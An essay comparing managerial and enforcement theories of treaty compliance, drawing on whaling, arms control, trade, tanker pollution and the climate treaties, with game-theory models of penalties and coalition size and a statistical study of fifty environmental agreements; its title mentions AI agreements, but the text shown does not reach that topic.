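# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, tested on the climate treaties and applied to AI agreements

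## What the two theories claim and which climate treaties test them

No world government punishes states that break treaties, and scholars of international law and international relations have long asked why states keep them anyway, and why they sometimes do not. Since the 1990s, much of the debate has been between two theories. According to the managerial theory, most failures to comply come from unclear rules, governments' lack of means, and the time that large changes take, so the remedy is help, clearer rules and openness. According to the enforcement theory, states will keep a treaty that demands burdensome changes only if each expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Climate treaties have used versions of both approaches, and the drafters of an international agreement on advanced AI would also have to choose between them.

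### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance means that a state does what a treaty requires of it. Simmons's survey of the field, *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998), distinguishes compliance from implementation and effectiveness, which people often confuse with it. Implementation means passing the domestic laws that should lead to compliance, but a country can pass them and still miss its target. Effectiveness is the degree to which a treaty changes behaviour or reduces the problem it addresses, and a badly designed treaty can have almost no effect even if every state complies.

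In a footnote to *On Compliance*, the classic statement of the managerial theory, Chayes and Chayes (1993) wrote that members of the international whaling convention had complied fully with the quotas their commission set, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. They still thought compliance was a fair first approximation to effectiveness, as long as one remembered cases like this.

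Later evidence supports only half of Chayes and Chayes's whaling example. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, agree that the catch limits were too high and that this became increasingly obvious within the commission's first decade. But from 1948 the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, also ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling that lasted about thirty years. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales in all and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710. Chayes and Chayes wrote too early to know this, because the disclosure came in 1994, when Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, published it (*Illegal Soviet Whaling*, 2016). The example still shows that compliance differs from effectiveness, since the permitted catch alone was too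 large. But it no longer shows full compliance, and it illustrates the risk of measuring compliance from states' own reports.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), critics of the managerial theory, define depth of cooperation in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country on course to cut its emissions by 25 percent signs a treaty that asks for 30, the depth is five percentage points. Nobody can observe what the country would have done without the treaty, so Downs and his colleagues suggest estimating it from the country's position at signing or from the trend in earlier years, though they admit that both estimates are crude. Depth matters because states choose which treaties to write and join, so a good compliance record may show only that they chose easy ones.

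### The managerial theory

Abram Chayes was a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes was a former Under Secretary of the Air Force. They begin their article by conceding that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. They knew of no evidence for the lawyer Louis Henkin's often-repeated claim that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and they doubted that anyone could collect any. A statistician would have no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The rival claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, cannot be tested either, because any calculation would be circular.

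Simmons similarly argues that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and that it is far from clear what that would be. Researchers can more easily calculate how often governments obey the rulings of courts and trade panels, but the governments that submit to such rulings are probably the ones already willing to give way.

In the managerial theory, the propensity to comply is a working assumption, which Chayes and Chayes adopt because it is useful to people trying to improve compliance. Downs and colleagues describe the finding that compliance is generally good as the bedrock of the managerial school. Other members of the school did report such findings, but Chayes and Chayes's 1993 article only gives reasons for thinking the assumption plausible.

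One reason is efficiency. Governments have little time for analysis, and they would use up much of it if they reconsidered whether each treaty obligation was worth following every time it became inconvenient. Following the rule is the easier default. Ministries also work by routine, and once a treaty is part of that routine, an official who wants to break it openly must do a lot of persuading.

Another is that treaties already reflect the interests of the states that sign them. No state has to sign, and each has years of negotiation in which to shape the text. Before the United States settled its position on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear its draft with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several other bodies. Through this process, officials partly discover what their country's interests are.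 Chayes and Chayes conclude that where noncompliance is endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests. They acknowledge that a state's incentives may look different when the time comes to comply, but answer that the promise itself changes those incentives, because other states now expect the promiser to keep it.

The last reason is that states feel bound by law. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited American countermove. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked a wide-ranging hostile reaction and put cooperation at risk for years. The care governments take over drafting also suggests that they feel bound, since they would not negotiate wording for a decade if they expected everyone to ignore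 it.

None of this guarantees compliance in a particular case, and states often fall short. But Chayes and Chayes argue that governments have rarely decided to flout their obligations. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who reviewed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They make an exception for human rights treaties, which some governments joined with no serious intention of keeping. They attribute most other failures to three causes.

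Treaty language can be ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand along the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. More detailed drafting helps, but it also creates loopholes. When the world trade rules prohibited import quotas, lawyers in the Nixon administration invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese steelmakers limited their own sales to the United States.

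**Some states lack the capacity to comply.** Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, regulators, data and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, as it required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

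Large social and economic changes take years, so a state on its way to compliance can look like a violator at a given moment. Treaties also tend to start with weak requirements and tighten them. The 1985 ozone convention contained no substantive obligations, the 1987 protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and by June 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out by 2000.

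As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes prefer to treat these causes as defences. If the other parties accept the defence, strictly speaking there was no violation. This is sound legal practice, but it makes deliberate cheating harder to find in the record, because a state that cheats will usually offer one of the same defences. For example, after the United States failed to react to the radars at 400 kilometres, the Soviet Union built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier failure to react had encouraged it.

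The managerial remedies address the causes of noncompliance. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and money and technical advice deal with incapacity. Transparency, which means that states report what they do and others can check it, should bring national policy into line over time. In practice these remedies merge into what the article calls jawboning. Other parties ask a state to explain its suspect conduct, examine the explanation in public and in private, and offer help with any real difficulties. Once the state runs out of excuses, it has to choose between complying and openly breaking the rule, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful country. Chayes and Chayes read the end of the Krasnoyarsk affair this way. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. But the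 United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome, so Moscow risked losing that progress if it kept the radar.

Soviet whaling gives the managerial theory similarly mixed support. Transparency mattered, since the large unrestricted catches ended in 1972, when an international observer scheme began after many years of Soviet opposition. But the three causes explain the violations poorly, because the bans on killing protected species were clear and the Soviet fleet needed no technical assistance to kill fewer whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham trace the catches to the production targets of Soviet state planners.

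Chayes and Chayes object to sanctions mostly on practical grounds. They argue that military and economic sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, that states therefore seldom use them, and that studying them draws attention away from the methods that produce most compliance. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they add that treaties rarely grant the power to impose sanctions, that states rarely use the power when they have it, and that sanctions will probably fail when they do. They also question the legitimacy of sanctions, since only major powers can impose them unilaterally, and mostly on weaker countries. They would reserve coercion for egregious cases.

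Some of their own examples do not fit. Exhortation in the whaling commission failed to move Japan for a considerable period, and Japan agreed to a temporary moratorium when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Japan also accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and the other members of the endangered species convention threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Both cases can be called egregious, but persuasion alone was failing in both.

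### Acceptable compliance, and the treaties where most is at stake

The managerial standard is an "acceptable" level of compliance, which Chayes and Chayes argue varies with the treaty, the behaviour and the moment. They compare it to speeding on American interstate highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police are content to keep speeding within bounds. No formula gives the acceptable level, so the parties settle it politically, continuing the bargaining that produced the treaty. The parties let late reports pass as technical lapses but react strongly when a violation threatens the whole arrangement, as Japanese ivory imports would have done. Chayes and Chayes think theorists have overestimated the free-rider problem, the temptation to enjoy other countries' restraint without contributing any, because most states go on complying even when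 a fair number of others do not. They accept that a regime could still collapse if defections passed a critical mass or a major power committed a flagrant breach.

The article predicts that states will show less of this tolerance where national security is at stake, because a state should be stricter the more it relies on the others' performance. The evidence it gives is mixed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states dealt severely with suspects. American pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s for reprocessing plants, which can yield bomb material, and the Security Council imposed inspections and the destruction of weapons on Iraq. Under the ABM Treaty, however, American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations but never seriously pursued withdrawal. Chayes and Chayes explain that the violations, including the Krasnoyarsk radar, did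 not affect the basic bargain that neither side would deploy missile defences.

That explanation holds only where an additional violation gains the violator little. One more radar did not shift the strategic balance, but a single hidden bomb programme might, and in those cases states used pressure rather than assistance. The article also counts North Korea as a success for pressure because the country accepted inspections in 1992. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so pressure can fail too.

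### The enforcement theory

Enforcement theorists start from the mixed-motive game, in which all gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate. A state can therefore sincerely want a treaty and still be tempted to break it. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes enforcement as a strategy of deterrence, meant to make states expect no gain from cheating so that they don't try it. The penalty has to match the temptation, so a violation that would save a state twenty million dollars in pollution control calls for a larger penalty than one that would save it two million. A penalty is any expected consequence that lowers the net gain from noncompliance, whether or not the treaty provides for it, and its lawfulness matters little. Examples are fines, ad hoc economic sanctions, a promised loan that never arrives, exclusion from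 another agreement, a damaged reputation, and other states breaking the same treaty in return. The theory does not imply that every treaty needs penalties, since no state gains by departing from, for example, a common procedure for emergencies at sea. Downs states explicitly that game theory cannot establish how many treaties are of this easy kind.

With a definition this broad, the two theories often describe the same event in different words. A managerial theorist sees the hostile reaction to a breach of the ABM Treaty as evidence that states take legal obligation seriously, while an enforcement theorist sees it as a large penalty. Aid also fits both theories, because it helps a state comply and the donor can stop paying it. If every unwelcome consequence counts as a penalty, the enforcement theory risks becoming circular, since one can find a penalty behind any act of compliance. Chayes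 and Chayes made this complaint about the realists. The theories differ on whether compliance depends on how large the expected loss is compared with the gain from cheating, and on whether help and exposure are enough when the gain is large.

### Three climate treaties

Governments have made three main climate treaties, and each put different duties on different states.

- **1992.** Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. All parties took on general duties, such as cooperating on technology and taking climate change into account in their policies. The developed countries and those of Central and Eastern Europe, which the convention lists in its Annex I, also had to take measures with the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.
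- **1997.** The Kyoto Protocol set binding numerical limits on emissions for the developed and Central and Eastern European countries that ratified it, at first for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no numerical limits. The United States signed but never ratified, so the limits did not bind it.
- **2015.** Under the Paris Agreement every party, rich or poor, must write a national pledge, formally a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renew it every five years. Parties must also report on their emissions and progress. They have to pursue domestic measures towards the pledge, but they have no legal duty to reach the number in it.

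The treaties also differ in their penalties. Kyoto's Compliance Committee had an enforcement branch that could impose consequences on states, while the Paris compliance committee may only assist and remind them. Comparing the treaties is therefore a useful test of the theories, but not a clean experiment, because the membership and the depth of the commitments also changed.

Downs and colleagues worked out what each theory predicts. If the managerial theory is right, there should be many treaties in which states changed course dramatically with little attention to enforcement, and self-interest should rarely explain violations. If the enforcement theory is right, treaties without penalties should be either shallow or widely violated. The table extends this reasoning to questions the climate record can help answer.

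| | Managerial theory | Enforcement theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who fails to comply? | Governments short of money, data or administrative skill, and parties to vaguely worded treaties | States with the most to gain from cheating, including rich and capable ones |
| What brings them back? | Aid, clearer rules, more time, and having to explain themselves to the other parties | An expected loss larger than the gain from cheating |
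| What happens as commitments deepen? | Compliance holds up if help and transparency keep pace | Parties adopt stronger penalties, or else they cheat, leave or avoid deep commitments |
| What happens when penalties are removed? | Little, because most states were not complying out of fear | Little in a shallow treaty; in a deep one, the most tempted states cheat, leave or bargain the commitments down |

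## The game-theory argument that deeper cuts need stronger penalties

Managerial theorists point out that states mostly comply with treaties and that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone. Downs and colleagues accept this but doubt that it shows penalties to be unnecessary, and they explain why with a story about a school board. A music teacher warns that budget cuts will ruin the district's orchestras. A board member who supported the cuts is sceptical, so she attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding, and counts the mistakes. She hears few in either place, even though her district's orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference.

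Her count ignores what the orchestras played. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler or Stravinsky, and it may then play Haydn very well. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the members to break. Because of this selection problem, a high compliance rate could mean either that states will keep any promise without the threat of a penalty or that they make only promises that need no penalty, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

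For example, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) observed in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that compliance with the 1992 framework convention was perfect, but that the convention did not require its parties to reduce their emissions. A few days after the Paris summit, Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether 195 states had agreed because the agreement required very little of them.

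The argument applies only to mixed-motive games, and Downs and his colleagues admit that it "fizzles" if such games are rare in the areas that matter. It does not apply to coordination games, such as setting a common procedure for emergencies at sea, in which governments may disagree over whose rule to adopt but none gains by breaking it alone. Downs suspects that young regimes begin with coordination agreements because mistrust is highest at the start. The early agreements of the Southeast Asian and Asia-Pacific regional groupings, for example, were often little more than statements of principle or plans for further talks. If he is right, a study of young environmental regimes will understate how much enforcement they need thirty years later.

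### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose that two states keep a treaty round after round. If one of them cheats, it gains an amount g in that round, because the other is still keeping its side. The other state then suspends the treaty for T rounds. In each of those rounds the cheat loses L, the difference between what it gets when both cooperate and what it gets when neither does. Governments care less about later rounds than about the present one, so the next round counts with a weight δ between 0 and 1, the one after that with δ², and so on. Cheating does not pay as long as

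g ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δ^T).

If δ is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent, two rounds of punishment deter gains up to about 1.85L. Endless punishment, which game theorists call the grim strategy, deters gains up to 19L. Each extra round adds less than the one before, and fourteen rounds deter gains up to about half of 19L. For a more impatient government with a δ of 0.8, perhaps because it faces an election, even endless punishment deters only gains up to 4L.

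Cheating may also go unnoticed. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of economic models of climate agreements, adds a probability q that the other members detect and punish a violation. In the notation used here, this multiplies the right-hand side by q. If the others catch only half of all violations, two rounds of punishment deter violations that gain the cheater up to 0.93L.

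Among the managerial remedies, transparency raises q in this inequality, while aid and cheaper technology lower g. But if L is zero, the right-hand side is zero however good the monitoring is. Chayes and Chayes think that a high chance of discovery deters violators even without sanctions, because it reduces their expected gain. That is true when the gain depends on secrecy, as with a hidden weapon that rivals could prepare for if they knew about it, but the owner of a coal-fired power station saves the same amount of money whether or not anyone is watching.

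Downs and colleagues then examine how g and L change as a treaty gets deeper. In their model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent, and a treaty lowers both tariffs by the same amount. Each state gains from the other's lower tariff, but would gain more by protecting its own producers while the other opens its market. As the cut deepens, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefit. For small cuts, their equations imply that doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut needs a threat of two punishment periods, deeper cuts need longer punishments, and no punishment of this kind, however long, can sustain a cut above 37.19 percent.

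The figure of 37.19 depends on the payoffs the authors chose, so it is not an estimate for any real trade agreement. But a ceiling appears in any case where the temptation to cheat outgrows the benefit of cooperating in this way. In the model, deterrence is also separate from fairness, since a penalty can work without resembling the offence or compensating the victim.

Real governments also make mistakes about who has cheated. Downs notes that a state may punish a violation that never happened and the accused may retaliate, which can start a downward spiral. His preferred solution is to require more evidence before punishing, but to make the penalty larger when that evidence exists. He concedes that politicians find this hard to defend at home, since their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations.

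### Arms, trade and oil tankers

Nobody can observe the payoffs of real governments, so Downs and colleagues look for deep treaties that held without much enforcement. They start with U.S. arms agreements since 1945. The first two strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union required little of either side. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none, the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started, and both could add missiles on submarines. The 1979 agreement cut the number of launchers and bombers but let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

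Later arms agreements made deeper cuts. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent. Neither had much provision for enforcement, so both look like counterexamples. Downs and his colleagues answer that these treaties may be shallower than they seem, because the Soviet political system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. They write that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour as a member with its behaviour during the Second World War. Their reply is weaker for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed. Awkward cases are also easy to explain away when a treaty's depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

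Trade is a better test, because the rules became stricter over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s lowered trade barriers much further and removed the veto. Since then, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, and the winner may retaliate if the loser neither changes its policy nor pays compensation. European Union members likewise strengthened their common court while deepening integration. Both cases show that governments thought deeper commitments needed stronger penalties, but not that the governments were right.

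According to Downs, the old veto had a political purpose. Leaders expected free trade to help them in most years, but knew they might badly want to protect an industry in a severe recession. So they agreed on penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow occasional cheating. On this view, governments choose the penalties as well as the commitments, and a weak penalty may be what they wanted.

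Violations provide a second test, because states should break treaties more often when the treaties tempt them to cheat. The managerial causes, ambiguity and incapacity, explain little about violations of the naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and so did an Italian cruiser. The treaty left some terms, such as "naval base", undefined, but that ambiguity doesn't explain why governments built ships a fifth larger than announced. Under the GATT, the United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports to please domestic producers. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions also often ignored the rules. Monitoring catches is expensive, but rich countries that could afford it were often the main violators, because they saw little point in restraining their own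 fishermen while others fished freely.

Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples, so the cases cannot show how common such violations are. But they do refute the stronger managerial claim that self-interest rarely plays a conspicuous part.

The most instructive of their cases is oil pollution from tankers, which managerial writers had counted as a success for their approach. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were costly and reduced cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks, so transparency clearly helped. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day.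 Because the change both improved detection and raised the penalty, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

### Why climate is harder than trade

In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels found that they broke the rules. The European Union drew up retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003. Barrett sees this as an example of how a treaty should work, because the threat was aimed at one country and Europe never had to carry it out.

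Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so one country can withdraw benefits from another without affecting the rest. A stable climate benefits all countries, including those that did nothing to protect it. If members of a climate treaty retaliate against a violator by burning more coal, they also harm themselves and every state that complied. The more members a treaty has, the less each one gains by punishing a violator.

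Downs objects that this rules out only punishment in kind, and that the penalty can come from outside the treaty. He is right, but the other members still have to be willing to impose it. Barrett warns that severe punishments are usually less credible than mild ones, and a climate treaty that requires large sacrifices needs severe ones.

The first climate promises carried no penalties. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut at home, and Barrett reports that none of them did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 percent. The pledges were not treaty obligations, however, so a managerial theorist could reply that the countries had no legal duty to keep them.

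### Treaties that have to survive forgiveness

The inequality does not account for countries' incentive to call off a long punishment. In Harstad's simplest climate model, the threat of endless punishment can sustain the best possible agreement among any number of countries if δ is at least one half. This would make climate cooperation rather easy. But once a country has cheated, all the countries, including the victims, would be better off forgiving it than polluting forever, and they can meet again and agree to forgive. A government that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment.

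Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore adds a second requirement, that the countries called on to punish must not prefer, as a group, to skip the punishment. He assumes N identical countries, each of which either cuts its pollution or does not. In the simplest version of his model, each cut costs the country making it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit d. No country cuts alone, because c is larger than d, but all are better off if everyone cuts.

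Now suppose that one country cheats for a round and then resumes its cuts. To make it pay, the other countries have to stop cutting for a round, during which each of them receives only d, the benefit of the repentant country's cut. If they forgave it at once, each would receive Nd − c. They will go through with the punishment only if d is at least as large as Nd − c, which means that full cooperation can hold only if

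N ≤ 1 + c/d.

If c is 4 and d is 3, two countries can sustain the treaty, since the punisher gets 3 by punishing and only 2 by forgiving. With three countries, each of the others gets 5 by forgiving, so the threat to punish is not credible. If c is 149 and d is 1, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1, because it spends 149 to receive 150. If c is 4 and d is 3, full cooperation among 150 countries would leave each better off by 446, but no treaty could sustain it.

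Barrett concludes that large groups can cooperate fully only when they have little to gain by it. In an earlier article, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he had found in two models that when many countries share a resource, treaties do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

The 1998 paper also uses the model to judge the dispute between the two schools. It adopts the strongest form of Chayes and Chayes's assumption, that every state obeys every treaty it has joined. In an example with five countries, again with c at 4 and d at 3, each country decides whether to join. Two join and cut, and each gets 2. The other three don't cut and get 6 each. A third country would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. If all five had cut, each would have got 11. Compliance with this treaty is perfect, but the five countries together get 22 out of a possible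 55.

No norm of international law obliges a state to join a treaty, so good faith among the members cannot solve the problem of states staying out. Barrett thinks that Chayes and Chayes considered compliance separately from participation, while Downs and his colleagues treated the two as one problem. In his view, the hard part is deterring states from staying out. The worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, so a threat that keeps it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation. When a country declines to join, the others know it and adjust their own cuts, but a member that cheats keeps benefiting from the others' cuts until they find out.

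Real agreements are much larger than these models predict. In the standard version that Harstad reviews, no more than three countries will join, whereas nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement. One explanation is that large treaties are shallow. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett describes treaties that every affected country joins, but where the parties still free ride by doing too little.

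Another explanation is that the standard model is too pessimistic. It assumes that when one member leaves, the rest stay. But suppose a treaty has five members, and each can foresee what would happen if it left. The remaining four would lose another member, since three is the largest stable group in the standard model. Leaving would therefore shrink the treaty from five members to three, which may be enough to make each country stay. By the same reasoning, groups of eight and thirteen can also hold together.

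Harstad describes another possibility, which depends on how long an agreement lasts. Under short agreements, countries invest too little in clean energy because those that invest will have to accept tighter limits at the next negotiation. If a member stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return, and the resulting low investment hurts the absent country too. For some costs of technology, this threat supports a fairly large coalition. The threat involves no sanctions, but it is still a penalty in the sense used here because it lowers the gain from staying out. The exact number of countries in a coalition therefore depends heavily on the assumptions, and Barrett's result is best read as a warning about large and costly commitments.

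### The managerial replies

Managerial theorists object that sanctions harm the states that impose them, and that a state that retaliates by breaking the treaty itself hurts innocent members along with the guilty one. Barrett's model supports their objection, since the threat of punishment fails because punishing harms the punishers. But the model doesn't support relying on persuasion instead. It predicts that states that cannot threaten credible penalties will settle for shallow or small treaties, and it gives no reason to expect persuasion to sustain deep ones. The harm to the punisher also depends on how a treaty is designed. Detaining a tanker, for example, hurts its owner far more than it hurts the port.

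They also point out that treaty bodies hardly ever punish anyone. Downs answers that punishment would be rare if penalties were irrelevant, but also if they worked perfectly, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. In the steel dispute, for example, the European tariffs never took effect, so a researcher who counted only imposed tariffs would have found none. Private settlements are just as hard to interpret, because the parties may have settled out of fear of the formal procedure, as defendants do when they accept a plea bargain.

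This answer reconciles the enforcement theory with the evidence but does not support the theory. Supporting it requires evidence of the threats themselves. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. Another test is whether deeper treaties contain stronger penalties. In a set of fifty environmental agreements, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of a treaty and the strength of its penalties.

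The deepest reply is that negotiation changes what states want. The model takes g and L as fixed, but governments that meet year after year may learn about the problem and come to value solving it. Downs calls scholars who hold this view transformationalists. They advise starting with nearly every country taking part, soft commitments, near-unanimous decisions and no coercion, because threats would drive reluctant states away from the discussion.

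Downs doubts that discussion accounts for most cooperation. Countries around the North Sea agreed to ban oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones, so a cheaper alternative seems to have mattered more than a change in countries' views. Information about environmental damage also reaches countries outside a regime, through the press and campaigning organisations. Long talks often lead nowhere, as those over Cyprus and between the two Koreas had when he wrote. Waiting for every country to agree can also delay cooperation. France and Germany started the European Coal and Steel Community without Britain, and he asks how long integration would have taken if they had first tried to persuade Britain to join.

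These examples show only that talk can fail and that technology can change interests without it. Downs does not claim that talk never works. The point about technology also weakens his own case for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They say they focus on penalties because policymakers know much more about imposing them than about changing prices or ideas.

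That defence is less convincing for climate, because governments can pay for clean energy directly. In Harstad's models, a country with plenty of renewable power is less tempted to burn fossil fuels. If members would otherwise be too tempted to break a treaty, the best version may require them to invest more in green technology than their emission limits alone would justify. The investment lowers g, so a smaller penalty is enough.

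### Ambiguity and incapacity as choices, and the risk of rewarding violators

The managerial theory treats unclear rules and weak administration as accidents that happen to well-meaning governments. Downs argues that governments sometimes choose both. Negotiators who cannot agree on a point may write something vague so that they can still conclude a treaty. He proposes testing whether ambiguity was accidental by looking at what the parties do once a dispute reveals it. If it was accidental, they should be eager to clear it up and should usually succeed. If they chose the vague wording because they disagreed, they will still disagree and the new talks will stall.

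Capacity is partly a choice too, because governments decide how many inspectors to hire and how closely to supervise them. An official may enforce a treaty weakly because that is easier or more profitable, even if the minister who signed it was sincere. The minister may not investigate until voters care. Downs observes that politicians often find new capacity for oversight after a scandal or a budget crisis. He does not claim that this explains all incapacity, and a poor country that has never measured its emissions may be unable to report them. But money and training will do less than managerial theorists hope when the officials who receive them have no reason to use them.

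Aid can also weaken compliance. If a country breaks a rule and receives money to help it comply, other countries may conclude that breaking the rule is profitable, or at least that complying is not urgent. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid an action when they are protected from its consequences. Downs infers this danger from the theory and gives no case of a state that broke a treaty in order to be paid.

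One of Kyoto's schemes had a similar problem. It let rich countries buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries, and many of the credits came from factories that destroyed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Barrett cites a calculation by the legal scholar Michael Wara that these factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Because the credits sold for far more than it cost to destroy the gas, the factories had a reason to make more refrigerant, and so more HFC-23, in order to be paid for destroying it. Eliminating the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. The factories broke no treaty rule, since developing countries had no emission limits under Kyoto.

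## Statistical comparisons across treaties

Case studies can show that a cause sometimes affects compliance, but not how often, and each side in this debate has picked cases that suit it. Some researchers have therefore compared dozens of treaties at once, or all the members of one treaty. Larger samples don't remove the selection problem, since governments still choose which treaties to sign, but they let researchers estimate how much it matters.

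### Fifty environmental agreements

The correlation of 0.74 between depth and penalties comes from the texts of fifty environmental agreements. Downs and two colleagues took them from a United Nations register, keeping those that were multilateral, in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provision or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five provided for a response such as "appropriate action", which was too vague to classify and may have meant help rather than punishment. The remaining ten specified a sanction, a procedure for imposing one, a fine, or enforcement through domestic law.

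On these counts, 70 percent of the agreements had no real penalty in the text, and Downs accepts that most agreements need little enforcement. He asks whether the treaties with penalties are the ones that change members' behavior the most. He and his colleagues scored each agreement on the strength of its enforcement provisions and on its depth. They measured depth by comparing what members were doing when the agreement was first signed with later published accounts of its impact. They do not explain the enforcement scale in the article. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is high for data of this kind and implies that differences in one account for a little over half of the differences in the other.

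A serious weakness of the depth score is that it measures how much behaviour changed, not how much change the treaty required. A treaty that required large cuts and that everyone ignored would score as shallow. Suppose that negotiators attached penalties to demanding treaties at random, and that members obeyed only the treaties with penalties. The scores would still correlate strongly with penalties, even though negotiators had not chosen the penalties to suit what each treaty required. So the observed correlation could mean that governments want penalties before they make demanding promises, as Downs argues, or that penalties make them keep such promises.

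Both of those readings favour the enforcement theory, but a third does not. Governments that care a great deal about a problem may both change their behaviour substantially and write strict clauses, in which case the clauses might add nothing. The baseline is a similar problem because the score counts any change after signature as the treaty's effect, including change that technology or prices would have caused anyway. Downs himself attributes American leadership on the Montreal Protocol partly to American chemical companies, which had developed substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals and so had reason to lobby for a ban. A before-and-after score would attribute some of the substitutes' effect to the treaty.

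The sample also leaves out all treaties that the United States declined to sign, perhaps because their obligations were too demanding or their penalties too harsh. Thirty-five of the fifty agreements had few or no enforcement provisions to score, so the correlation must depend heavily on the other fifteen.

Downs calls his depth measure crude and recommends healthy scepticism about the data. He also concedes that, as with the trade rules, the figure may show only that governments believe penalties work. To test that belief, a researcher would need many deep treaties that were alike except that only some had penalties. Few such sets exist, because governments usually attach penalties to deep treaties.

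Downs used the same fifty agreements to test the transformationalist advice that a treaty should start with nearly every state as a member, soft duties and no coercion. Fourteen of the agreements had followed all of this advice. Seven others had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted new members one after another. The median agreement among these seven was 53 percent deeper than the median among the fourteen, and the difference remained significant after controlling for the number of members. Nearly a third of the fourteen seemed to have achieved nothing.

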